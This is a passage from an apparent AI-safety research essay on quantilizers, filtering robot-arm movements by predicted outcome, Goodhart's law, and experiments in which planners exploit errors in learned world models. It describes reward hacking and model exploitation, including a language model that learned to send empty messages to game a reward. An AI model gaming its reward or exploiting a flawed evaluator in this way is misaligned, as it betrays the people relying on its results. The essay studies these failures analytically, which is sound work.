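A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among the top 110 movements. If all 100 false matches are among them, it chooses a false match 91% of the time. With q = 0.01, it chooses among 11 movements, all of which may be false matches. The same is possible for any q below about 0.09.

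The filter applies about 13 bits of selection here, and the 0.1-quantilizer only 3.3. Together they can make a movement up to about 91,000 times as likely as it was among the proposals, rather than the ten times one would expect from q alone.

Suppose that a serious accident has a hidden cost of 1, that real matches cause one accident per thousand movements on average, as a person clearing the table might, and that every false match causes one. The average hidden cost of the base is then 0.001 without the false matches and (1,000 × 0.001 + 100 × 1)/1,100 ≈ 0.092 with them.

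| q | Movements in the top slice | Largest possible share of false matches | Cost bound without false matches | Cost bound with false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 9.1% | 0.001 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 18% | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 9.2 |

The false matches make the bound about 92 times as high at every q. At q = 0.1, the household is guaranteed at most 92 accidents in 100 evenings, instead of at most one. At q = 0.01, the bound is 9.2, which rules out nothing because no movement has a cost above 1.

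A false match need not be a disaster. It may just leave a plate in a slightly odd position that no person would have chosen. If false matches had an average hidden cost of only 0.01, the base average would be about 0.0018, and the bound would be less than twice the original one. But we can't tell from the human record which kind of false match to expect.

To keep the bound within twice the original, the base can contain at most about one false match per thousand real ones. With the same proposals, the predictor could wrongly accept only one movement in 10 million, a hundredfold improvement on its error rate of one in 100,000. If the proposals improved instead, so that one in 100 was a real match, the predictor could keep its current error rate and false matches would still make up only about 0.1% of the base. I expect improving the proposals to be easier in many cases, since engineers can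 often start from a controller that already handles crockery.

Harder tasks have fewer real matches, so a larger share of the base is false. With the same predictor, if only 100 of the 10,000,000 movements were real matches, half of the base would be false, and if only ten were, 91% would be. *NOVA* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that search for new knowledge, where genuine discoveries become rarer as the system finds more of them. If the verifier's error rate stays fixed, invalid results eventually enter the collection faster than genuine ones. When the system also learns from its collection, the errors change what it proposes next. Something similar would happen to the arm if an engineer retrained its proposals on movements that passed the filter without checking their actual outcomes.

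Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in computer programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests miss some errors, and extended versions with many more hidden tests. For each task and model, they generated at least 50 solutions (at least 200 on HumanEval), kept the ones that passed the original tests, and ran the extended tests on those. Weaker models produced fewer correct solutions, and a larger share of their solutions that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Some models did so much worse that no amount of resampling would have let them match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

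They then assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best policy for all four models they compared was to stop after at most five attempts, even if further attempts were free. With higher penalties, making no attempts was sometimes best. The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts allowed, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be false. If the same holds for the robot arm, a match found only after a very long run of rejected proposals is less trustworthy than one found at once.

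### When the ranking favours false matches

The worst case in the table requires the quantilizer to rank false matches above nearly all the real ones. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the ranking, the top slice is like a random sample of the base, so for every q, on average 9.1% of it is false and the expected hidden cost stays at 0.092. All of the added harm in this case comes from the filter rather than the quantile step.

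Most real cases presumably fall in between. If a false match is twice as likely as a real one to reach the top slice, false matches make up about 17% of the slice. If it is ten times as likely, they make up half.

False matches can be overrepresented at the top even if their average score is no better than that of real matches. Suppose the scores of both follow bell curves with the same average, but the scores of false matches are twice as widely spread. A wider spread is plausible because a predictor's errors tend to be larger for actions unlike those in its training data. False matches then make up about 22% of the slice at q = 0.1 and about 75% at q = 0.01. The wider spread also puts many false matches at the bottom of the ranking, but the quantilizer never chooses those.

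Errors in matching and ranking are likely to be much more closely related when both steps use the same predictor. The software predicts one outcome for each movement, checks whether a person could have produced that outcome, and then scores it, so a mistake in the prediction affects both steps.

For example, suppose the arm's utility function gives higher scores for clearing the table faster, and the predictor sometimes shows a plate passing through a glass, as can happen in 1X's generated videos. Going around the glass takes eight seconds, and going through it takes five. Both movements are predicted to leave a tidy table, so both pass the filter, but the impossible one scores higher. The error that makes this movement look humanlike also makes it look fast. If all 100 false matches are such shortcuts, they take the first 100 places in the ranking, and the worst case listed in the table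 occurs.

Other utility functions would do less damage. If the household only cared about the order of the plates in the rack, a false prediction about a glass would probably not raise a movement's rank. Some rankings could even help. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were also less readable than correct programs, on every measure they tried and for models of varying ability. A quantilizer that ranked programs by readability would therefore rank many of these incorrect programs low, and its top slice might contain a smaller share of them than the base does.

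Ranking the matches with a separate predictor might break the connection, but only for damage that the utility function counts. If the predictor correctly predicts the collision with the glass, it will rank the shortcut low as long as the utility function counts broken glasses, but even a perfect ranking won't push the shortcut down if the utility function ignores the damage.

It is also unclear how often a separate predictor would foresee what the first one missed. The closest evidence comes from a study of ten language models that judge written answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of each pair of judges. At that correlation, the ten judges together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)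 reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Replacing both predictors with better ones might therefore make their errors more correlated.

Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, another kind of judge, and finds that their errors are correlated too. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

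*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Three leading models from different developers had an average overlap in their errors of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks, and the paper concludes that failures depend more on the particular model than on how difficult the criterion is to judge. But whether an overlap of 16.1% is high or low depends on how often the judges are wrong, so the figure alone doesn't show that their errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either judge makes, two independent judges would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

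I suspect that a separate ranking model would usually keep the quantilizer well away from the worst case, but that the share of false matches would still exceed the 9.1% expected if the errors were unrelated. All of this evidence concerns judgments about text, which may be a poor guide to predictions about crockery. Two predictors trained on recordings of the same robot would have the same gaps in their training data, so if no recording shows the arm hitting a glass, both may get the collision wrong.

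### What an outcome description leaves out

Even a perfect predictor would not be enough, because it predicts only what the outcome description includes. Suppose the description records where each plate and glass ends up and whether it is broken. The person lifts the plates off the table, but the arm drags them to the edge first, which scratches the wood. The predictor correctly predicts that every plate will reach the rack intact, so the arm's movement really does match the person's on the described outcome, even though it causes damage that the person's did not.

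A machine that copies a person's movement exactly also gets benefits of that movement that nobody described. Lifting the plates protects the table even if nobody has thought about scratches. Matching by outcome ignores the movement and compares only what somebody chose to record. In the notation above, b is zero, but k is no longer the person's average hidden cost, because real matches include actions that scratch the table.

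Such an omission can occur when a model predicts what computer code will do. An overview of world models by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, discusses the Code World Model, which the FAIR CodeGen team described in September 2025. The model predicts what a program will do, line by line, without running it. It tracks local variables and the functions in progress, but not global variables or effects outside the program. Two programs could then have identical predicted outcomes even if only one of them deletes a file.

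The false passes Stroebl and colleagues counted are of this kind too. Their tests run each program and check the real output, so there is no prediction to get wrong, but they don't cover everything the program should do. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other solutions failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. The remedy was a larger set of tests, which describes the outcome more completely.

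The arithmetic of false matches therefore applies to both prediction errors and omissions from the description. If we count an action as a false match whenever its full result differs from a human one in a way that matters, b includes both, and b/(pq) limits their combined share of the quantilizer's choices. More training data for the predictor may reduce its errors, but it won't reduce omissions, such as scratches on a table that the description leaves out.

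Omissions can also systematically favour harmful actions. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about worlds with limited resources. If an agent optimizes only some of the features people care about, the outcome can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for the rest. Care is one such limited resource for the arm, because it can move faster if it isn't careful with the table's surface. A ranking by speed therefore favours careless movements, just as it favours impossible shortcuts through glasses.

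Even with a perfect predictor, a filter would also accept any outcome that appears in the human record, including the person's rare accidents. Suppose the person broke a glass on one evening in a thousand. A clumsy arm breaks a glass much more easily than it clears a table. If 1,000 proposals would clear the table and 9,000 would reproduce the outcome of the accident, then accidents make up 90% of the base, even though each was predicted correctly and matches a human outcome. Conditional sampling avoids this because it draws outcomes in the person's own proportions, so only about one target in a thousand is a broken glass. To keep the human average with a filter, the designer would have to reweight the accepted actions to restore those proportions.

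A designer can reduce omissions by describing outcomes in more detail, such as the condition of the table, the floor and the other furniture. But each added detail is another thing the predictor can get wrong, and it also excludes some acceptable movements. If the stricter match removes half of the real matches and none of the false ones, the false share in the example rises from 9.1% to about 17%. If it removes the same fraction of both, the share doesn't change, and if it removes mainly false matches, the share falls. A description that included the exact time each plate reached the rack would probably match nothing the arm can do, since the person carries several plates at once and the arm carries them one by one.

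## Proofs about choosing actions with an imperfect model

If we know how many false matches a predictor lets through, b/(pq) limits how often a quantilizer can pick a false match. Several theorems bear on whether choosing actions with a flawed predictor also tends to favour its mistakes. None of them is about matching by outcome, so we need to check which of their assumptions hold for it.

### When a model gets the order of two policies wrong

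Researchers who train agents inside learned models usually mean something harmful by "model exploitation". *RENEW* (2026), for example, describes a policy that discovers transitions the model misestimates and uses them to earn high returns, which don't carry over to the real environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define the term more broadly. Take a policy to be a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

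J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model.

Suppose a robot arm earns one point for every plate it puts in a rack, until the rack tips over and it can earn no more. Filling the rack from the left is safe, and filling it from the right tips it over 10% of the time with each plate. The model has this the wrong way round. If each point counts for 90% as much as the one before, filling from the left is really worth 10 points and filling from the right about 5.3. In the model the two values are swapped, so an agent that plans with it will fill the rack from the right. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an abstract version of this example in one of their proofs.)

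Their main theorem shows that such reversals are almost impossible to avoid. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. Unless all the policies have the same value, a model has no reversals on such a set only if its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking.

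The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect its value in reality and in the model. If some change raises the real value and lowers the modeled one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. Otherwise, the two values rise and fall together. Both values are ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so if they agree in this way in one small region, they agree across the whole space of policies.

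Restricting the agent to sensible policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and to the set of those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. The theorem assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, which a robot arm has only if we divide its movements into small steps.

I think the result is less dramatic than it sounds. If a model's ranking of policies differs from the true ranking, then either it reverses some pair or it differs only about ties, for instance by giving equal values to two policies whose true values differ. The theorem adds that the second case can't occur on a large set of policies, so a model that ranks them incorrectly must reverse some pair.

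On a finite list of policies, it is sometimes possible to blur the differences between policies without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied this for reward hacking, in which two reward functions, rather than two models, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that for any finite list and any reward function, some second reward function ranks the list differently without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition missing from the original proof and show that no such guarantee holds for models.

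Bhamidipaty and colleagues' counterexample has two situations, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third takes it in only one of the situations. Whatever each action leads to, the first policy is worth the most and the second the least, so every model ranks the three correctly. No model is exploitable in this example, so it gives us no reason to think that a short list of policies is dangerous, although Bhamidipaty and colleagues present the missing guarantee as bad news.

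### What a reversal means for a quantilizer

A reversal can be harmless, either because the two policies are almost equally good or because both are so bad that no agent would choose either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

A model without reversals isn't necessarily safe for matching, either. A filter accepts or rejects each movement based on whether the model predicts a human outcome. If a predictor overrates the tidiness of every movement by the same amount, it could rank all the arm's movements correctly and still wrongly accept a hundred of them.

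The theorem does apply to agents that sample their actions. Consider all the policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If q is below 1 and every action has some base probability, this set contains an open set around the base distribution, so an imperfect model will normally rank some pair of policies in it in the wrong order. But such ranking errors can't break the quantilizer's bound.

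Searching for the closest match is more exposed to reversals. If the reward is 1 when a movement ends in the target human outcome and 0 otherwise, a reversal means that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a movement that is actually less likely to succeed. The search picks the highest-rated movement, so it errs whenever a reversal changes which movement ranks first. We can't tell from the theorem how often that happens or how much worse the chosen movement is.

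To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model ε-exploitable if two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way in the model. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 per step. They write δ for the model's largest error, which is the greatest distance, over all situations and actions, between the predicted and real probabilities of what comes next. If γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward, the agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no reversal larger than ε can occur if this number is at most the "safe horizon":

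H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ steps. This is 11 steps for a model that is never off by more than 1%, and 101 steps for one that is never off by more than 0.01%. Looking ten times as far ahead therefore requires reducing the model's maximum error by a factor of roughly 100.

This guarantee is hard to use for matching because δ is the largest error anywhere. The predictor in the earlier numerical example wrongly accepted only one unsuitable movement in 100,000, but if it assigns probability 1 to a plate passing safely through a glass that the plate is certain to hit, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. The formula can also be far too cautious. In a small example with three situations, a model with δ = 0.14 did not reverse the order of any of the policies that Bhamidipaty and colleagues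 compared, although the bound allowed a reversal of up to 5.58 points.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the gap between a policy's value in the model and in reality is at most a constant times the total prediction error the policy encounters. A robot arm that keeps to movements the predictor gets right will therefore do about as well as predicted, even if the predictor is very inaccurate elsewhere. The largest possible gap comes from a policy that treats prediction errors as rewards and seeks them out, and the paper proposes using such a policy to find where the model needs more data. A search for actions with human-like predicted outcomes isn't meant to seek out errors, but if real matches are very rare, most of the matches it finds may be prediction errors.

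### Accuracy on average and worst-case error

Taylor's 2016 piece on Goodhart's law derives the quantilizer a second time, from an assumption about average error. Let g(x) be the estimated value of action x and f(x) its real value. The designer doesn't know f but knows that the average size of the error over a base distribution D is at most k. The agent should do as well as possible against the worst f consistent with that bound.

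1. The worst f is never higher than g, because underestimates would only help the agent. The error c(x) = g(x) − f(x) is then never negative, and its average over D is at most k.
2. The worst c puts all the error on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to D. If the agent has made that action t times as likely, it loses t × k on average.
3. For any given t, the agent should get the highest estimated value it can without making any action more than t times as likely. As before, the best way to do this is to be a quantilizer, here with q = 1/t.
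4. It should choose the q that gives the highest guaranteed value, which is the average of g over the top fraction q, minus k/q. If this is negative for every q, it should do nothing.

Suppose the estimated value averages 2 over the whole base distribution, 10 over the top tenth and 20 over the top hundredth. With k = 0.5, the guaranteed values are 1.5 for q = 1, 5 for q = 0.1 and −30 for q = 0.01, so the 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee. With k = 1.2, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is −2, and plain imitation (q = 1) is best at 0.8. With k = 3, all three guarantees are negative, and the agent should not do the task.

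The random choice is essential. Carey points out that if an agent instead penalizes unusual actions and then takes the action with the highest resulting score, it still tends to settle on a single action, and in the worst case all the error falls on that action. The same is true of a search for the closest match that penalizes movements unlikely under the proposal distribution.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a similar worst case for a method that draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model. In this case, the true reward rises along a list of answers while the estimated reward falls, so the method overfits to the estimate. The paper also proves that any method of selecting among samples needs a minimum number of samples to come close to a target distribution. This requirement also affects conditional sampling when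 the arm's proposals rarely lead to the outcomes people bring about.

Taylor's derivation requires a small average error over the distribution the quantilizer samples from. In matching by outcome, the quantilizer samples from the accepted movements, but an engineer may have tested the predictor on random proposals. An average error of k over the proposals can become k/p over the accepted movements and k/(pq) after the quantilizer chooses.

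Testing a predictor on the movements it accepts measures the error that matters, which a test on random proposals can miss. In the earlier example, the predictor wrongly accepted 100 of 10,000,000 proposals, and these false matches made up 9.1% of the movements it accepted. An engineer who tried out 100 accepted movements would find about nine false matches. An engineer who tried out 10,000 random proposals would have about a 90% chance of finding none, and might conclude that the predictor was excellent.

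If the engineer measures the error on accepted movements, the guarantee holds again with the new value of k, but this takes many tests. If n tests turn up no false matches, we can be 95% confident that the true share of false matches is below about 3/n. In the earlier example, keeping the safety bound within about twice its original value required a share of no more than about one in a thousand, so the engineer would need about 3,000 tests with no false matches. Each test has to be carried out physically with real glasses, and someone has to check the table for scratches. If the engineer later changes the proposals, the filter or the predictor, the results may no longer apply.

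### The tail of the error distribution

Taylor assumes the worst possible error. If errors are more like random noise, the effect of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. They keep only the top fraction α of options ranked by M and calculate how G changes as α shrinks.

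If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, Goodhart's law is very mild. The correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and G keeps rising.

Now suppose that G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average G of the options that pass rises with the threshold at first and then levels off. Once the threshold is so high that even the best options need a large error to pass, raising it further doesn't help, because it removes good and bad options at the same rate.

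If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, average G rises with stronger selection and then falls back to its level without selection. With a threshold of 1,000, an option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 999 to pass, and one with G = 0 needs at least 1,000. These are almost equally likely under a power law, so passing gives almost no information about G. Selection beyond the peak is harmful because it loses the improvement from weaker selection. This can change if G also follows a power law. When G has the heavier tail, high scores mostly come from good options, and the correlation between score and G among the selected options approaches 1.

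Falling back to the unselected average is much worse for matching than for ranking. If a quantilizer ranks human actions with power-law errors, this result implies that the agent is at worst about as good as an average person. With such errors, a search that ranks machine proposals by their predicted closeness to a human outcome is only about as good as an average proposal, which can be useless because most random movements of a robot arm, for example, don't clear a table.

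El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with heavy-tailed errors, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. With ρ = 0.99, this means keeping at least 14% of the options, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The filter in the earlier example kept 0.011% of the proposals. If we treat it as a ranking by predicted closeness, the required correlation is within about six billionths of 1. This is only a rule of thumb. In one of their cases with a power-law goal, selection became harmful only at about 22 bits, while the rule puts the limit at 8.

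The assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal doesn't fit matching well, because the largest overestimates are for the worst movements. A predicted match can't be better than perfect, so the model can't overrate a movement that really puts everything in its place, but it can greatly overrate one that breaks all the plates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that this kind of dependence can be disastrous. In their example, very large errors are more common when G is lower. As selection gets stronger, the average of G falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of G. But their example needs a measure with no upper limit, and predicted closeness has one. Once a search has found movements that are predicted to match perfectly, the risk depends on what share of them actually don't.

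A simulation in the same paper comes closer to an outcome predictor. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed, and the designer's model of the user underestimates this drift. Of 100,000 possible settings for the algorithm, the one that scored highest in the model got 61,099 points. With the correct amount of drift, it scored only 986, while the best setting scored 56,539. The correlation between the two scores across all settings was 0.8, so the model looked fairly good overall despite its large error on the setting it ranked highest.

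Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. With normal distributions, they find that the goal still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error. In an example with heavy-tailed errors, where large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, they find that selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero.

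In this example, the lighter the error's tail, the faster the goal falls as the threshold on M rises. This seems to be partly because fewer options pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. If we measure selection by the fraction of options kept instead, the paper's formulas give the same result for every tail it considers. When selection is strong enough, the average goal among the top fraction α is about α, compared with 1 before selection. A quantilizer fixes this fraction, so in this example the dependence between goal and error lowers the average goal, and a lighter tail doesn't help.

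### Hidden effects that may be good or bad

Both of Taylor's derivations amount to assuming a hidden cost that is never negative. Carey worked out which strategy gives the best guarantee under other assumptions. If hidden effects can only be harmful and can be arbitrarily large, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, although the best q may be 1, which is pure imitation. This happens, for example, when all actions have about the same utility, because the agent then has nothing to gain by departing from imitation.

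If hidden harm can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. A maximizer is guaranteed the utility of its best action minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the average utility minus k. If the best action is worth 20, the average is 2 and k is 0.5, maximizing gives the better guarantee as long as c is below 18.5. A quantilizer has no advantage over a maximizer here, because every action in its top slice could do the full harm c while hidden benefits elsewhere in the base distribution keep the average harm low.

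Only exact imitation keeps a guarantee if hidden effects have no limit in either direction. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, and an agent chooses the first 51% of the time. If the first action does a million units of hidden damage and the second a million units of hidden good, the effects cancel out on average for people, but the agent does 20,000 units of net damage on average. The million could be any larger number, so there is no limit on the damage.

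Matching by outcome can't keep this guarantee in practice. The machine doesn't take the person's actions, so it would have to bring about every outcome exactly as often as the person does, and the hidden effects would have to depend only on the outcome. Any prediction error that changes these frequencies, even slightly, would remove the guarantee. But I don't think this is much of an argument against matching in particular, because nothing else meets the standard either, not even the same person, who will clear the table slightly differently next year.

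Which assumption fits depends on the task. Carey thinks it is reasonable to assume unlimited effects in both directions for fully general, autonomous tasks, where an action can have complicated effects far into the future. For some narrower tasks, he thinks it may be enough to consider only hidden harm. This requires that the people who set the task express everything important in either the utility function or the demonstrations, that doing somewhat better than a person is good enough, and that the machine doesn't make very large hidden benefits less frequent. Clearing a table seems to fit, since most of its hidden effects are scratches and breakages. However, matching makes demonstrations a weaker way to express what matters, because it keeps only the demonstrated outcomes and discards the movements.

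### Errors in a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping an agent close to a learned model of what people do, which a designer might try in order to avoid predicting outcomes, may not constrain a capable agent much. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs all computable hypotheses about human behaviour and gives simple ones more weight, and an agent whose KL divergence from that imitator must stay within a limit. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator still gives some probability to people responding with a simple new behaviour, and pursuing reward as effectively as possible can be such a behaviour. The agent can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence that depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, but not directly on the amount of human data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events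 rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. In an experiment, they had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it whenever the student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 20 nats (units of KL divergence) per conversation, the model learned to send empty messages, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral. That limit lets an agent follow with certainty a course of action to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in 485 million.

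An imitator can be wrong about what people do, while an outcome predictor can be wrong about what the machine's own action will do. The imitator typically gives a small probability to an action that no person would take. An agent with a KL budget uses up some of it by taking that action more often, and a quantilizer can take it with at most 1/q times the probability that the imitator does. Neither limit applies when the outcome predictor wrongly matches the action to a human one, because the filter then treats it as fully humanlike. More recordings of people can correct the imitator, at least in familiar situations, but not the outcome predictor.

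## Experiments on searching a learned model for actions that reach a goal

We can't learn from theorems how often real predictors make the kind of mistake that a search will pick out. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a planner searches a learned model for actions whose predicted result resembles a goal image. This is matching by search, except that the goals don't come from a record of human behaviour.

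### Early examples

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player's score is the number of time steps survived, up to about 2,100. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also move in ways that made a fireball disappear as it formed, but neither method works in the real game.

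Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a "temperature" setting that controls how random the learned game is. At a temperature of 0.1, their agent scored 2,086 on average in the learned game but 193 in the real one, slightly below the 210 for random play. At 1.15, it scored 918 in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, well above the 750 that counts as solving the task.

The dramatic scores at a temperature of 0.1 aren't a good measure of model exploitation, because the simulated monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the agent does. The model is wrong about every policy, so the agent doesn't need to search for its mistakes. The result at a temperature of 1 is a fairer example. The agent scored 1,145 in the learned game and 868 in the real one, although both scores varied widely between games.

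Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, likened planning with a learned model to an adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts the input to a trained model until it gives the output they want. They argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. In one test, the planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves. Its valve settings looked fine in the learned model, but in the simulator they pushed the pressure above the limit of 300 kilopascals.

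How much the planner exploited the model depended on the task. Neither of the two planners tested exploited the model when balancing a pole on a cart, which takes only one control. When making a simulated two-legged animal run, a planner that followed gradients exploited the model badly, and one that used the cross-entropy method exploited it less.

### Longer searches and worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a preprint, measured this effect on world models released by other groups. Its main example is Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts numerical features of future camera images. A plan consists of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts the state after each block.

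The planner uses the cross-entropy method, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 300 candidate plans from a bell curve and refits the curve to the 30 whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal image. It returns the average plan of the final curve.

Most studies execute only the search's final plan, and often let the agent replan afterwards. Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan after every round, always from the same starting position, on 148 Wall problems. The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

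They also measured the true cost, which is the same distance calculated from the image the simulator reached. On Wall, it began to rise after round 11. A planner can fail because the model predicts the wrong result or because the distance measure misjudges a correctly predicted result (*CARE-WM*, 2026). A faulty distance measure alone would not make the predicted and true costs diverge, so much of the problem on Wall must come from the predictions.

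The decline was much smaller on two tasks with another model, LeWM. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

Tian and colleagues summarize the effect as the percentage of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan failed to solve. On Wall, at least one round produced a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, and the final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52%. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the percentage ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

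This measure makes the damage from longer search look larger than it is, because it counts a problem as lost even if only one earlier plan happened to solve it. The best single round on Wall solved about 83 problems, so stopping every search at the same round could not have kept all 122. The number of solved problems fell by about 25 between that round and the last. On Cube, the final plans failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the number solved was only about nine below its peak.

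They also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared the predicted and true costs, which shows more directly what the planner was selecting for. At round 10, a candidate with a predicted cost one unit lower than another's had a true cost about 0.85 units lower on average. By round 20, this difference had dropped to 0.44 units, so more than half of the apparent advantage was prediction error. This is probably because the early candidates differ in whether they head for the goal at all, while the later ones are all predicted to end close to it and so differ mostly in their prediction errors.

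### Failures that look like successes

If the model's predictions showed which plans would fail, a designer could discard those plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores of how suspicious a plan is, on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. A score that always did so would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

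The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest state in the training data did no better than guessing, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other methods for detecting unusual inputs scored 0.56 and 0.63. The share of actions outside the range of the training data did a little better on Wall, at 0.63, but scored only 0.56 on Cube.

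The distance result is a problem for matching by outcome. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, as did 95% of those on Cube. A filter that accepts an action if its predicted outcome resembles a recorded one makes much the same comparison. If the training images were a record of human outcomes, such a filter would probably accept nearly all of these failing plans.

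Restricting every action to the range of the training data helped only partly. In tests by Tian and colleagues, it cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom, but the share stayed at 16% on Cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been out of range, and the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.52 on Wall but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom and slightly on Cube, so the restriction also excluded some useful plans.

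The large losses on Wall came from a mismatch in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues briefly retrained the model on positions corrected with the simulator, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The same retraining with the original labels made little difference.

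Wall therefore arguably shows the effect of faulty data rather than of imperfect predictors in general. The 52% shouldn't be taken as typical, and the other tasks with the same planner better indicate the usual range. But the model's error on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake, so anyone who relied on that error to approve the predictor would have had no warning. A home robot's training data could easily contain a similar mistake, such as a joint sensor with the wrong scale.

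A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee fewer lost problems either. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues recalculated some statistics stored inside the released model, which cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012. The share of lost problems still rose from 7% to 10%, though that is a difference of only a few problems.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues repair the planner with a "round-trip check". They train a small inverse model on pairs of real images and the actions taken between them. During planning, this model infers the actions that would lead from each predicted state to the next. If the inferred actions differ from those in the plan, the planner adds a penalty to the objective it minimizes. For example, a plan gets a penalty if a block of its actions adds up to ten units to the right but the inverse model infers a five-unit movement from the predicted states.

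The check compares only the sum of the five actions in each block, because many sequences of actions can connect the same starting and ending states. On TwoRoom, a network could infer the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of the individual actions were no better than always guessing the average.

In each round, the planner only compares candidates for the same problem, so the penalty can work without identifying every failing plan. It works if failing plans tend to have a larger mismatch than working ones and the penalty for the extra mismatch outweighs the advantage that the model mistakenly predicts for failing plans.

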